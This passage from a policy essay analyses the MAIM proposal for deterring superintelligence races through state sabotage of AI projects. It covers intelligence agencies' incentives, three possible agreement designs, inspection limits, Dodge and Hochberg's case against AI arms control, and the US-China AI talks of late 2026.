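### Judging a rival's progress

A nuclear attack would be unmistakable, but superintelligence might arrive in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should count as too far. They argue that even if a rival worked in the open, outsiders might not be able to tell how dangerous its AI was.

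Even AI developers often don't know how capable their models will become, and foreign spies would have to judge this from a distance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that companies have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A model can also improve a lot after its main training, when engineers give it better tools.

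*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to misjudge a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and think it was racing to superintelligence. Or they might count chips and datacenters and miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior officials in both the outgoing and incoming American administrations. Arnold adds that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets to get ahead.

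Lowering the standard of proof can greatly increase the share of alarms that are false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts watch 1,000 projects, of which 50 are real bids for dominance. If they recognize 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless projects, they raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of the alarms are correct. If they lower their standard and catch 98 percent of the real bids but flag 30 percent of the harmless projects, they raise 49 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so only about one in seven is correct. An agency would probably take more blame for missing a real bid than for a false alarm that stayed secret, so it has a reason to prefer the lower standard even if it wants no extra money.

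AI companies could make the errors worse. Karl Mueller of RAND, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), advises the leader in AI not to oversell its military potential, because a frightened rival might attack. But he notes that companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment. A foreign intelligence service could then report their claims as evidence of that potential.

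Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable warning line, because in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how bad the attack would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. That is a fair defense of vague threats, but a vague line leaves more of the decision to the people who interpret the evidence.

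MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening to respond if the rival crosses it. Until inspections begin, intelligence agencies would be almost the only ones judging whether the rival had done so. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Satellites and independent researchers can already detect much of this activity, so such a line would also weaken the agencies' control over that judgment, though it would delay some of AI's benefits.

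### Would the agencies resist an agreement?

Secrecy makes a sabotage mission hard to give up in a negotiation. Governments publish few details of intelligence budgets, so most legislators could not see what the mission cost or whether an agency had closed it. A government can't easily promise to end a program it won't admit exists. But secrecy also leaves the unit that runs the mission with few allies who can defend it in public.

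Access would probably matter more to the unit than money. Suppose inspectors ask for a datacenter's activity logs to check how much computing it has done. The logs might also reveal an intrusion that took two years to achieve. The agency responsible would have reason to oppose the inspection, or to insist on one that counted chips and left the software alone. It could honestly argue that its hidden access was a better check on cheating than an inspection in which the host controlled what inspectors saw.

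The agency could also use its control of the estimate to tell the president that the rival was cheating, while withholding the evidence to protect its source. Nobody outside the agency could then know whether the warning was sound or self-serving.

The opposing argument is that a MAIM agreement could preserve the agencies' work. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, wary states are unlikely to accept limits on AI unless they can detect and stop violations. They argue that deterrence leads toward an agreement because each side would rather see the other's work clearly than race without knowing what the other is doing. The agencies would press for inspections, and their sabotage could still be used to enforce the agreement. A unit that expected to keep its job under the agreement would have little reason to oppose it.

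The record of sabotage against Iran gives each side some support. The United States shelved its Nitro Zeus plan after the 2015 agreement with no public sign of resistance, but the Mossad opposed a revived agreement for years.

### Three possible agreements

The agencies' reaction would depend on how an agreement dealt with sabotage. The table compares three designs. Under the first, states would share information about their AI projects but accept no limits on them. The other two would ban certain work, such as fully automated AI research, and differ in the penalty for violations.

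| | Transparency only | Limit enforced by sabotage | Limit that bans sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage units | Keep the mission but may lose hidden access | Gain a recognized, lasting mission | Lose the mission but may keep access for spying |
| Intelligence analysts | Gain data but lose some control of the estimate | Gain, because their findings could trigger an attack | Lose influence if inspectors judge compliance |
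| Inspection agencies | Gain work | Gain work but may have to defer to the spies | Gain the most work and authority |
| Leading AI companies | Risk exposing trade secrets | Can't automate their research fully, and stay exposed to attack | Face the same limit without the threat |
| Companies close behind | Also risk their secrets | Gain time to catch up | Gain time to catch up |
| Datacenter owners | Pay for visits but face fewer mistaken attacks | Must leave their sites vulnerable | Gain the most security |

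A sabotage unit might well campaign for the limit enforced by sabotage, which is the closest of the three to the 2025 paper. Once the limit was in place, the unit would have a conflict of interest, because it would help decide whether the rival had broken the rules, carry out the punishment, and then advise on whether the world was safe enough to stop. The joint off-switch would reduce this conflict because no single country's unit would control it, but the units would lose autonomy, so they might resist it.

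Datacenter owners have the opposite interest. They would have to build in remote places, do without fortification and tell their insurers that foreign governments had a recognized right to disable the datacenters. Mueller notes that so many private companies own parts of America's AI infrastructure that deliberately keeping it vulnerable would be politically difficult. Unlike the sabotage units, these companies have money and many allies in Congress. They might readily accept inspections if the alternative was to remain a target.

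Agencies would fight hardest against a ban on sabotage, and the difficulty of verifying compliance would give them a good argument. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. But governments have other penalties, such as cutting off chip supplies or imposing sanctions like those Obama threatened before the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking.

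### Inspection and secrets

All three designs depend on inspectors learning enough to check compliance without learning a country's other secrets. The arms control researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in a chapter of the RAND collection that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector checking what an AI model is for might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the country's plans for it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets.

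Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easy to recognize instead of trying to limit AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would do this, for instance by requiring digital watermarks, special chips or separate networks. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry backed the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year.

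The cartel works only if cheating brings a small, temporary advantage. Vaynman and Volpe say it would fail if the first country to build human-level AI could use it to eliminate its rivals. MAIM assumes a very similar danger. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about that danger, the cartel would not hold; otherwise, states have much less reason to threaten sabotage.

The dead zone is a stronger objection to checking what a model does than to counting the chips in a building, because a count reveals a country's total computing power, which is sensitive, but not its algorithms. This suggests a way to test an agency's motives. An agency that objects to inspections because they would expose secrets should be more willing to accept a chip count. If it opposes even that, it is probably protecting its mission, unless it can show that chip counts miss the real danger.

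### Possible remedies

A government could have an office with no part in sabotage judge the rival's progress. The United States now leans the other way, because one officer runs both Cyber Command and the NSA. Separation would not guarantee accuracy, since the State Department bought no missiles in 1961 and still forecast far too many Soviet ones. But it would give leaders a second opinion, as Israel's ministers had in 2022 when Military Intelligence and the Mossad disagreed about Iran. The office would need the saboteurs' raw reports as well as their summaries, and an agency that had spent years on a break-in would be reluctant to share the raw reports.

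A government could give the sabotage mission an expiry date, so that it ends unless somebody acts to renew it. Two American surveillance powers have had such dates. Congress renewed Section 702, which covers foreigners' communications, in 2012, 2018 and 2024 after intelligence officials argued that they could not do without it. It let Section 215, the basis for collecting Americans' phone records, lapse in 2020. The NSA had by then stopped collecting the records because the program was costly and error-prone, although the director of national intelligence had still asked Congress to make the power permanent. An expiry date thus seems to work best on a mission that the agency no longer values much. It could also weaken deterrence, since a rival might wait for the mission to end. Tying the date to an event, such as a year of successful inspections, would reduce that problem.

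One option is to bring in outside reviewers, but Team B showed that whoever chooses the reviewers can largely determine their conclusion. The 1995 JASON study of nuclear testing is a better model, because independent scientists worked with experienced weapon designers to answer a narrow technical question. Such people would be hard to find for AI, since many of the best-qualified researchers work for companies that would gain or lose from the verdict.

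Washington could offer the agencies verification work at home, since a rival would be unlikely to accept Cyber Command's hackers as inspectors. After a ban on sabotage, somebody would have to search American datacenters for hidden Chinese code, and the people who plant such code know best where to look. They would need permission from the datacenters' owners but not from Beijing. The work would preserve their skills, which would be useful if the agreement failed, but it would also make it easier to return to sabotage.

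Separating the estimate and offering work at home look most useful, because the first addresses the agencies' control of information and the second addresses their fear of losing their purpose. Neither would help much if the president wanted the agreement to fail.

### The case against any agreement

The agencies would serve the public by resisting the agreement if it were a bad one. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that any agreement with China on AI would be bad. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded and sold semiconductor companies.

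Opponents of international controls on AI expect China to cheat while American courts and regulators hold American companies to the rules. They think China favors controls because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They also doubt that inspectors could verify compliance, since the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. They argue that the United States should instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and expertise, and develop AI as fast as it can.

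The worry about cheating is well founded, since the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons through Biopreparat despite having joined the Biological Weapons Convention. But that treaty had no inspectors, whereas American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy the missiles banned by the INF Treaty. These cases are a reason to distrust agreements that nobody can check, but not all agreements.

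On verification, Dodge and Hochberg largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe but go further, saying that computing power can't be inspected or limited. Yet their own policy requires the United States to know where advanced chips go and who uses them. If it can do that well enough to hold China back, inspectors could use some of the same methods to check an agreement. Otherwise, their policy is unlikely to work either. They admit that current controls have gaps, citing an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and at least 11 Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted American chips through cloud services.

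A pause could help a country that is behind, depending on the terms. A cap on computing power at present levels would preserve America's large lead in datacenters, while a cap on the abilities of the best models would give China time to catch up.

The biggest gap in Dodge and Hochberg's argument is China's likely response to an American sprint. If Chinese leaders believed they were about to fall permanently behind, they might attack American datacenters, the danger MAIM tries to manage. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that hardened datacenters and a fast enough pace would leave China no good opportunity to attack, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that putting a large datacenter underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

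### The American and Chinese talks of late 2026

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington that week. Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They signed no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

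On September 25 the White House announced the warning channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House calling the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, and the Chinese government calling it AI. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

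In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to test advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The choice matters because the Treasury has no sabotage mission to protect, whereas an intelligence agency would learn a great deal from the other side's reports. If China reported that a training run had failed for unknown reasons, it might be telling American saboteurs that their attack had worked.

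Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, and that the United States had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. The announced guardrails include no inspections, so they fall short of even the transparency agreement. There is no public sign that any intelligence agency opposed them, which is unsurprising because the agencies give up nothing.

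The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements from the meeting. Even a written promise would not restrict a sabotage unit whose officers already choose its targets.
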